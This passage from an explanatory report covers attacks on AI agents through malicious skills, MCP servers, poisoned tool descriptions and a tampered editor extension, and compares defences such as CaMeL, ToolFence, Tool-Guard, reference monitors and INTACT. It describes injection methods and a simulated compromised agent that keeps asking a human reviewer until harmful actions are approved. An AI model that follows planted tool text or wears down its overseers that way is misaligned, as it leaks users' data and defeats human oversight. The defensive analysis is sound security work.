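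Five of the malicious repositories had a combined 2,482 stars, and the researchers suspect that someone inflated the number to make the projects look trustworthy, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). One of the fake skills was also on skills.sh, which displays results from outside scanners, and three of those scanners, from Gen, Socket and Snyk, had passed it. The skill was still listed on November 29, three days after AIR's count, according to Infobae's *Alertan sobre plugins falsos de Claude Code que esconden troyanos* (2026).

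A user who tried the skill would have found that it worked, and one who looked at its popularity would have seen an apparently well-liked project. The check that Holzbauer and colleagues used might also have failed, because it tests whether a skill fits the project around it, and a full copy of a legitimate project includes documentation and code that match the skill.

Two simpler checks would probably have succeeded. Comparing the copy with the original would have shown the added files, and a person who read the folder could have asked why a skill for polishing text needs a Windows program. AIR advises users to be suspicious of programs unrelated to a skill's stated function and to download skills only from the original developer.

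The three passes were weak evidence even before this case. In June, Judson and Hess (2026) of the software auditing company Trail of Bits reported in *The sorry state of skill distribution* that they had got test skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's skill scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh.

Similar copying has affected other AI projects. Help Net Security's *AI developers targeted via trojanized GitHub repositories* (2026) describes attackers who cloned well-known repositories and left the front page and the original contributor's name in place. The malware consisted of several files, none of which looked alarming by itself. Netskope, the security company that investigated, notes that automated scanners tend to examine files one at a time.

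### When the attacker persuades a person

In many of these cases the agent's judgement hardly matters, because a person has already chosen the tool. For example, fake MCP servers were disguised as helpers for cryptocurrency exchanges. The Hacker News reported on December 3, 2026 that a user had to find one, copy it from GitHub and connect an agent to it. The malware then ran without any planted instruction to mislead the model.

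The attackers therefore manipulated what a person would see. The application security company Apiiro tried 54 searches that a developer might make on GitHub, and one of the attackers' repositories came first in 18 of them. Of the 1,319 accounts that had endorsed, copied or posted on the repositories Apiiro measured, 1,222 appeared to belong to a batch of fake accounts. A bot had made nearly all the code changes, which kept the projects looking active. The addresses to which the malware diverted payments had received about $49,900, though this may not equal the victims' losses.

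A malicious tool can also come under a familiar maker's name. On October 29, 2026, a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, an add-on for code editors, appeared in the marketplace of Cursor, an AI coding program. It stayed up for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 users, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). Because it used the genuine extension's name, users could receive it just by updating. Its code ran as soon as the editor loaded it and tried to give the attacker lasting access to the computer.

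Mistakes in the malware and its lack of administrator rights prevented that access on many machines, but the malware still sent the attacker information about them. According to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026), Cursor removed the extension and closed the whole marketplace while it checked the other extensions, replaced its access keys and rebuilt the service. The company did not explain how the tampered package got in, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code, estensione falsa su Cursor installava backdoor SSH*. Without that explanation, users can't tell whether the marketplace's checks failed or the attacker bypassed them.

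Letting a person refuse each tool call, as MCP officially recommends, would not have helped in either case. The fake MCP servers ran their malware before the agent's first call, and the extension needed no call.

### Why approval prompts are weak

Approval prompts can help when the malicious step is an ordinary tool call. Suppose the sales agent asks an employee for permission to send the weekly report to the formatter. If the prompt lists the inputs and they include the managers' home addresses, the employee may well object.

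More often, nothing in the prompt looks wrong. It shows the tool's name and perhaps its description, both of which the attacker wrote, and the input is the report the formatter is supposed to receive. The raters in the Utah study found refined malicious descriptions no more suspicious than honest ones, even with several to compare, and an employee looking at a single prompt has less information than they did.

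A request may also seem more trustworthy because it comes from the user's own agent. TrendAI's *Malicious OpenClaw Skills Used to Distribute Atomic macOS Stealer* describes skills that exploited agents as trusted intermediaries to deceive their users. The user and the agent can each take the other's apparent acceptance as a reason to go ahead.

Repeated permission requests make matters worse. Suppose a coding agent asks for permission 50 times a day and one request in 5,000 is harmful. A user who approves everything will make about one mistake every 100 working days, and may not notice it. Reading each request for 20 seconds would take about 17 minutes a day, or nearly 28 hours over those 100 days, to catch one bad request. These figures are invented, but they show why approving by habit can feel sensible. None of the marketplace studies above measured how often users refuse requests, so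 they can't show how strong the habit is.

Automating the decision removes the tedium, but the software can still be persuaded to approve a malicious tool. In the *Friendly Fire* demonstration, an automated check approved a malicious program that the project's documentation presented as a routine security step.

Approval prompts would probably work better if they were rare and if the host program, which the attacker doesn't control, wrote them. For the formatter, the host program could name the server and state that the agent is about to send a sales report to a company it has never dealt with. The employee could then judge whether their own company has agreed to share sales figures with this supplier, which they can't learn from the tool's description.

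### Closed catalogues

If buyers are so poor at judging tools, someone more skilled could vet them and offer only those that pass. A closed catalogue like this seems to have helped in the Cursor incident, since nobody reported a malicious version of the extension in Microsoft's marketplace. But the incident doesn't show that Microsoft's checks would have stopped the tampered package, because the attacker may never have tried to publish it there. Microsoft also allows only its own products to use that marketplace, so Cursor and similar editors had to rely on a more open one, which contributed to the risk their users faced.

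Thorough checks also limit how many tools a catalogue can offer. Trail of Bits maintains a collection of skills and plugins for Claude Code and reviews the code of each one before adding it, according to the *trailofbits-skills-curated* page on the index site VibeIndex. The collection contained 27 skills when VibeIndex listed it, while skills.sh offered 86,800 in March 2026. If each review took two hours, one full-time reviewer would need about 87 years to check everything on skills.sh, not counting updates.

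Most marketplaces save this effort by checking less. Holzbauer and colleagues report that skills.sh requires no login to publish and lists a skill once someone installs it with the marketplace's own program. SkillsDirectory moderates submissions and applies more than 50 automatic rules. ClawHub hosts and reviews its skills, but researchers have collected hundreds of malicious ones there. According to *Third-Party Claude Skills Could Backdoor Your Code*, publishing a malicious skill took only a text file and a week-old GitHub account. A "reviewed" skill may therefore have had anything from an automatic scan to a careful reading, and users have to find out which.

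Search rankings can lead users to a malicious tool even when a good one is available. In 2025, a developer lost about $500,000 in cryptocurrency after installing a fake extension in Cursor, according to SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft*. The fake ranked fourth in the search results and the genuine extension ranked eighth. A small catalogue with only one entry for each job avoids this problem because there is no ranking to manipulate.

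Losing breadth matters much less to a company whose agent does one job. The sales agent needs only a handful of tools, so its owners have time to read a formatter's code, run it on an invented report and check each new version before use. A developer who tries several new skills a week would spend far more time on the same checks and might start skipping them. Even after a careful review, the company has to decide how much of the real report the formatter should receive.

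## Permission scoping: limiting the harm when the agent is persuaded

If the formatter has passed its review, the agent has been persuaded that the report can't go out without it, and an employee has clicked "allow", every earlier defence has failed. The harm then depends on permission scoping, which means limiting the data that a tool, or the agent calling it, can access and the actions it can take.

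Scoping helps even if nobody knows whether a tool is honest, because it reduces the cost of trusting a malicious one. When a leak costs $19,900 and blocking an honest tool costs $100, the rule that Hermon and colleagues derived blocks any tool with more than a 0.5% chance of being malicious. That meant rejecting both the formatter and the honest stamping tool, which each had a 1% chance. If tight permissions cut the cost of a leak to $900, the threshold rises to 100 ÷ (100 + 900), or 10%, and the company can use both.

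### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles for secure systems. Under one of them, least privilege, every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves investigators fewer programs to check after an incident.

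The sales agent needs only last week's figures from the database. If a programmer gave it a password for all the customer data because that was quicker to set up, the formatter's maker could persuade the agent to hand over customer records too.

Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's other principles affect how a company should write its rules. Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in such a system usually blocks something legitimate, and people notice quickly. If the system instead allows everything that no rule forbids, a mistake lets someone in and may go unnoticed. Complete mediation means checking every access for authority, so Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check.

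Their glossary also has a term, confinement, for what the company wants from the formatter. It means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that the program can't release that data.

### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to files there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to write there, so it overwrote the billing records.

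The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy's solution was a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it. A user with no right to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

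An agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It acts with the company's authority while reading text by the formatter's maker, who has no such authority. If that text persuades the agent to email the report to a stranger, the email system sends the message because the request comes from an authorised agent. Under Hardy's approach, the agent would hold a capability to send one message to the managers, and nothing the formatter's maker wrote could change the recipients.

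Capabilities prevent outsiders from using someone else's authority to access things they were never meant to reach. They protect the report itself less, because the company intends the formatter to receive it.

### Limits on code, calls and data

A company can limit three things:

- **The tool's own process.** The operating system can restrict which files the formatter's code opens and whether it can use the network.
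- **The agent's calls.** A program between the agent and its tools can restrict which tools the agent calls, with which values and how often.
- **The data in a tool's inputs.** The same program can restrict which information the agent may pass to which tool.

These limits stop different attacks. The fake cryptocurrency servers stole data before the agent had called any tool, so only a limit on the servers' code could have contained them. A limit on the agent's calls stops it from emailing a stranger. Only a limit on data restricts what the formatter receives in an ordinary call.

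The designs below mainly limit calls and data. A company has to restrict the tool's own code separately, for example by running it in an isolated environment.

### CaMeL: planning before reading untrusted data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the precursor of these designs. It works roughly as follows:

1. A model that sees the user's request, but no untrusted data, writes the plan as a program.
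2. A second, quarantined model processes untrusted material, such as emails.
3. A special interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its origin and with who may read it.
4. Before a tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy.

In the sales example, the plan would be complete before the formatter returned anything, so its result couldn't add a step. The labels could also stop the agent from passing the sales figures to anyone outside the company, including the formatter.

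CaMeL completes fewer tasks than an undefended agent, but the size of the drop varies between tests. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) reports that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) reports 43% for CaMeL on Qwen3-max, compared with 66% for the undefended agent. The gap may arise because CaMeL depends on the model's ability to write a working program for the task. In the *ToolFence* timing test, CaMeL took 81.7 seconds on average, about 13 times as long as the undefended agent.

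### ToolFence: permissions tied to specific values

ToolFence keeps the ordinary agent loop and puts a checking program between the model and its tools:

1. Before the agent starts, a separate model reads the user's request and a reviewed list of tools. It writes a set of permissions, each covering a tool, the allowed sources of its sensitive inputs and, for actions that change something, the number of uses.
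2. Whenever the agent proposes a call, a program with no language model in it checks the call against these permissions. It also checks that the task has reached the right stage.
3. If no permission covers the call, another model, isolated from the agent, decides whether the user's request requires it. If so, ToolFence adds a narrow permission, and the agent has to propose the call again.

In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to pay $100 to BillPay, and planted text names a different recipient. The tool and the amount are correct, so a list of approved tools would let the payment through. ToolFence rejects it because the recipient doesn't match the one in the permission. The equivalent for the sales agent is permission to send one email to the managers' addresses.

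The table shows the attack success rates that Li and colleagues measured with Qwen3-max.

| Benchmark and type of attack | No defence | CaMeL | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: text in tool results | 21.2% | 0% | 0% |
| MCPTox: poisoned tool descriptions | 38.1% | 12.3% | 6.1% |
| ASB: text in tool results and stored memory | 40.2% | 10.4% | 4.2% |
| AgentLAB: instructions spread across a long task | 76.3% | 35.2% | 29.4% |

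Without attacks, ToolFence completed 1 to 4 percentage points fewer tasks than the undefended agent on these benchmarks, while CaMeL completed 22 to 26 points fewer. ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as the undefended agent.

The checks on sensitive inputs provide most of the protection. Removing them in a test with Llama 3.3 70B raised attack success from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing only the option to add permissions during a task hardly changed attack success, but the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%.

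In another test, five unauthorised calls got past every check. All came from one task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. The number came from the right source, so checking its origin couldn't reveal the fraud.

The long tasks in AgentLAB expose a weakness that matters more for tool injection. Li and colleagues explain that an attacker can spread instructions across several records until a malicious action looks like a necessary step to both the agent and the reviewing model, which may then approve too broad a permission.

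### Isolated planning: separating tools from one another's descriptions

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, built a defence called Tool-Guard that stops a poisoned description from steering the agent's use of other tools. It hides some tool descriptions while the model considers others:

1. All tools start in one group, and a second group, for tools that others may have influenced, starts empty.
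2. At each step, the model plans twice, once with each group's descriptions, and can answer that no tool in the group is suitable.
3. Before a call runs, one check asks whether it fits the user's request and the steps so far. Another asks whether its inputs come from the request or from earlier results. Neither check sees the tool descriptions that the attacker may have written.
4. If a call fails either check, Tool-Guard moves the tool it named into the second group and the model plans again.

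Suppose the formatter's description tells the agent to email a copy of the report to an outside address. The second check should find no source for the address, so the email tool moves to the other group. The model then receives the email tool without the formatter's description, and should propose sending the report to the managers. The email tool remains available even though the rejected call used it.

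On AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini, attack success fell from 10.31% to zero, or from ten of the benchmark's 97 tasks to none. The researchers also tried attacks designed to beat the checks, including tool descriptions that falsely claimed the malicious step was required for safe completion. None of these succeeded, presumably because the checks don't read descriptions. One attack that automatically refined its wording succeeded in two of the 97 tasks (2.06%).

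Tool-Guard used about 1.5 times as much text and took 3.7 times as long as running the agent with no defence. Splitting the tools mainly helped the agent complete its tasks. In a test with GPT-4o, the two checks without the split held attack success to 2.06%, the same as the full system, but the agent completed only 56% of tasks when nobody attacked, compared with 72% with the full system.

Tool-Guard would probably allow a call to the formatter, because formatting a report is a plausible step before sending it and the report comes from the agent's own earlier work. The formatter could then return a new email address in its result. Since the second check accepts values from earlier results, the address might seem to have a legitimate source.

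### Fixed rules and taint tracking

Aljumaily and colleagues assume that an attacker may control the model completely, and they rely on a reference monitor, a program that checks every call against fixed rules. They built four versions of the monitor and ran each with two small models, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, in 156 attack episodes for each pairing of model and version. They also counted how many of 33 effective attack calls each version would allow, including calls with disguised inputs such as misleading web addresses.

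| Rules in the monitor | Attacks that succeeded, 1.5B model | Attacks that succeeded, 7B model | Attack calls allowed, of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% | – |
| List of permitted tools | 42% | 67% | 27 |
| Simple checks on inputs | 10% | 21% | 18 |
| Stricter checks on inputs | 9% | 22% | 6 |
| Permissions tied to the task, plus a rule on confidential data | 1% | 8% | 1 |

These tests measured separately how often the model was persuaded and how often the attack then worked. With the strictest monitor, the two models still proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of episodes, but the monitor allowed only 2 and 12 of the 156 attacks. In most other studies, a lower success rate could come partly from the model's own resistance.

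The strictest monitor didn't reduce the share of ordinary tasks completed. The 7B model completed 99% with or without it, and the 1.5B model improved from 50% to 71% because the monitor also blocked some of the model's own mistakes. The monitor's permissions exactly matched the actions the test counted as authorised, so its near-zero results partly follow from the test's design, as the researchers acknowledge. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and both models are far weaker than current ones.

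All 14 attacks that succeeded made the agent write a false report. The agent was allowed to write the report, and a rule about tools and recipients can't check whether the report's contents are true. The formatter could exploit the same gap.

Taint tracking can help by labelling data by origin, so that a system can treat anything derived from an untrusted source with more care. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an older system, ADEPT, that labelled each new file with the highest secrecy level of the data used to create it. CaMeL labels individual values, whereas Aljumaily and colleagues use a simpler version that marks the whole session once the agent has read untrusted content. A person must then approve actions that the monitor would otherwise allow, such as writing a report or sending an email.

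The test was only a simulation, with a model that always obeyed the attacker. Taint tracking lowered the share of attacks that succeeded from 23.1% to 8.7%, and the average harm from 0.69 to 0.26 on a ten-point scale. People had to approve about 0.57 actions per ordinary task. The harm scores depend only on which tool the agent used, so a false report always scores 3, even if it changes a supplier's bank details and could cost the company far more than that score implies.

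### INTACT: limits for web pages

Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, applies similar ideas to agents that browse the web. Browsers already limit what each part of a page can do. A link can open another page, but a paragraph can't, whatever its text says. An agent that reads the whole page as text loses these distinctions, so a paragraph can persuade it to click something elsewhere. Iqbal's system, INTACT, restores them:

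1. As the page loads, INTACT records which script created or changed each element, and marks anything from a third party as untrusted.
2. It works out what each element can do, such as accept a click or some typing.
3. The model considers one element at a time. It sees the user's request, that element and a list of the actions chosen so far, but not the text of other elements.
4. Ordinary code carries out the chosen action on that element only, if the element allows it, and asks the user before acting on third-party elements.

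The first step matters because browsers attribute such additions to the site itself. On 1,270 real pages, this caused them to miss 58.7% of the third-party elements.

Iqbal then tested INTACT on 1,091 of these pages with planted attacks. The model was told to follow planted instructions even when they conflicted with the user's task, so the results show what happens after an agent has been persuaded. An ordinary agent, which planned from the whole page, followed the attack on 73.1% of pages. With INTACT, the model proposed an attacker's step on 12.8% of pages, and none of those steps would have led to anything more than a request for the user's consent.

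In 546 of the attacks, the attacker planted a form field to collect data from elsewhere on the page. The ordinary agent copied the data in 345 cases. INTACT never did, because its model could not see the data while processing the attacker's field. The model did sometimes propose clicking the attacker's "Continue" button, which looks harmless by itself.

The restrictions raised the median planning time from 2.5 to 83 seconds and roughly doubled the cost. Iqbal estimates that running the model's calls in parallel would reduce the time to 12.5 seconds, but has not built this version. On 40 tasks (3.7%), a model acting as judge rated the ordinary plan suitable and INTACT's unsuitable. INTACT's plans also lacked about 30% of the steps in the ordinary plans, though many of these, such as answering cookie notices, were unnecessary. Iqbal compared the plans without carrying them out, so it is uncertain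 how much the restrictions would reduce task completion.

INTACT handles links, buttons and form fields. If its rules were extended to WebMCP, the agent would have to ask the user before using a formatter that an advertiser's script had added to a page. A malicious formatter from the site itself would get through, because INTACT assumes that the site is honest.

### What the designs assume about the tool

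Most of these designs defend against text that misleads the agent. They offer less protection against a tool whose code or operator is malicious.

| Design | Misleading tool descriptions | Malicious code or operator |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Not the main target, which is text planted in data | Not the main target, but its labels could withhold data from a tool |
| ToolFence | Covered | Treats results as untrusted, but assumes someone has reviewed the tool's identity and effects |
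| Tool-Guard | Covered | Assumes the tool's code is unchanged |
| Aljumaily and colleagues' monitor | Not tested | Assumes the tools are trustworthy |
| INTACT | Covers third-party page content, but not tool descriptions | Treats third parties as untrusted, but assumes the site is honest |

Of these assumptions, the most useful against an unknown formatter is that someone has reviewed the tool. ToolFence builds its permissions from the list of reviewed tools, so a formatter that isn't on the list shouldn't get a permission. If a reviewer mistakenly approves a formatter, ToolFence will probably let the agent call it, because ToolFence mainly checks values such as recipients, accounts and amounts, and the text of a report may not count as sensitive.

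### The formatter, rule by rule

The company can combine the limits as follows:

| Rule | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The formatter has no database password, and the agent can query only last week's sales | Anyone using either of them to fetch customer records | Misuse of last week's sales figures |
| The formatter runs on the company's computer, with no network access and no files beyond the report | Its code sending out copies or reading saved passwords | Changes to the report |
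| The agent can email only the managers' stored addresses | Sending the report to a new recipient | Sending the managers a false report |
| The formatter has a single input, the report's text | Collecting addresses or the agent's conversation | Misuse of anything in the report |
| The agent can call the formatter once per run | Repeated calls that ask for more data | Everything that one call allows |

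The network access rule does the most to protect the figures, because a formatter that can't communicate with the outside can't easily pass them on. It could still insert a link that contains some of the figures and sends them to the formatter's maker when a manager clicks it. The company can prevent this by removing any link that wasn't in the original report.

If the formatter runs on its maker's server, the company can't confine it. The maker receives the sales figures every Monday and can do anything with them. The other rules still protect the customer database and the managers' addresses, but not the sales figures. A rule against sending confidential data outside the company would block this formatter, so the company would have to decide whether neater reports are worth an exception.

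The company may be able to avoid this choice, because a layout tool seldom needs the real numbers. The agent's host program could replace each figure with a placeholder, send the text to the formatter, and put the real figures back into the result. The tool's maker would learn what the company reports on, but not how much it sold. This doesn't work if the formatter has to draw charts or fit columns to the size of the numbers, and someone has to write and maintain the extra code.

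Placeholders also make falsification harder, since the formatter can't change a total it never receives. It could still swap two placeholders, delete a line or add a sentence about new bank details. If the tool only changes the layout, a program can fairly easily compare the returned text with the original and reject any change of wording or order. A tool that summarises or rewrites the report is supposed to change the wording, so a person has to read the result.

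### The effort of writing the rules

Rules like these take more work as the number of tools grows. Hardy saw this at Tymshare, where each new permission created security holes in previously safe programs, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs. The rule for when a program could open a file eventually needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Incomplete rules can let attacks through. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a fully compromised model and removed rules at random from the strictest monitor. The average harm was 0.69 out of 10 with every rule in place, 1.62 with 80% of them and 3.21 with 60%. With fail-safe defaults, a missing permission would block the call instead, so the company would lose work but no data. Similarly, when ToolFence could no longer add permissions, the agent completed fewer tasks but was no easier to attack.

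ToolFence reduces the labour by having a model write the permissions for each request. This seems to work reasonably well on benchmarks. In one test, its permission rules blocked none of 227 legitimate calls. But someone still has to classify every tool's effects correctly, and the permissions can be wrong if the model misunderstands the request.

For the sales agent, writing the rules by hand is manageable, because the job and the recipients are the same every week.

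### Broad tasks

A general assistant is harder to restrict. An agent asked to deal with everything in an inbox may need to read any message, open any attachment and write to almost anyone. Some legitimate tasks also depend on outside instructions. Li and colleagues give the example of a website that emails a one-time login code and tells the user to enter it on a confirmation page. An agent that refused all outside instructions couldn't log in.

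Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that fixed rules work poorly when legitimate inputs come from untrusted data, or when only a language model can work out what the user's request permits. Their approach suits tasks with a known list of actions and values. They suggest industrial control as one example but haven't tested it there.

Companies can avoid part of the problem by splitting a broad job between agents. One agent could read the inbox and draft replies but not send them, while another, which never reads incoming messages, sends the drafts a person has approved. Each then needs fewer permissions than one agent doing both. But a planted instruction can still affect the drafts, so the split helps little if the person approves them without reading them.

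### Widening permissions under pressure

A blocked agent may ask for more access, and a user facing a deadline may grant it. Li and colleagues note that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts. If employees routinely expand the formatter's access whenever a run fails, its maker can get whatever permissions they want by making runs fail.

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a compromised agent that repeatedly asked a person to approve harmful actions, with no monitor checking its calls. The simulated reviewer initially caught 90% of them, but tired and became less careful as requests accumulated, and the agent got a severe action approved in every episode. Even with a reviewer who never tired, the agent succeeded in 92.6% of episodes, because it could keep asking until the reviewer made a mistake. Automatically refusing everything after the first request cut severe actions to 17.3%.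 When the strictest monitor checked calls before the reviewer did, no severe action got through, however many requests the agent made. The reviewer is invented, so the percentages are less reliable than the ranking of the safeguards.

Letting a model approve new permissions avoids tiring people, but the model's mistakes can last. ToolFence stores the general form of each permission it approves and can reuse it in later sessions without a new review, which halved the number of reviews in one test. It rechecks the specific values each time, but if the reviewing model wrongly approved an outside formatter as necessary for a sales report, that approval could carry over to the following Mondays. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to treat remembered checks of this kind sceptically.

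It is safer if neither the agent nor the person waiting for the report can widen permissions. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, separation of privilege, recommends requiring two keys held by different people, so that deceiving one of them isn't enough. If the formatter fails, the host program could send the report unformatted and pass the request for more access to the security team. The managers would still get the report on time, and the team could find out why a layout tool needed the network.
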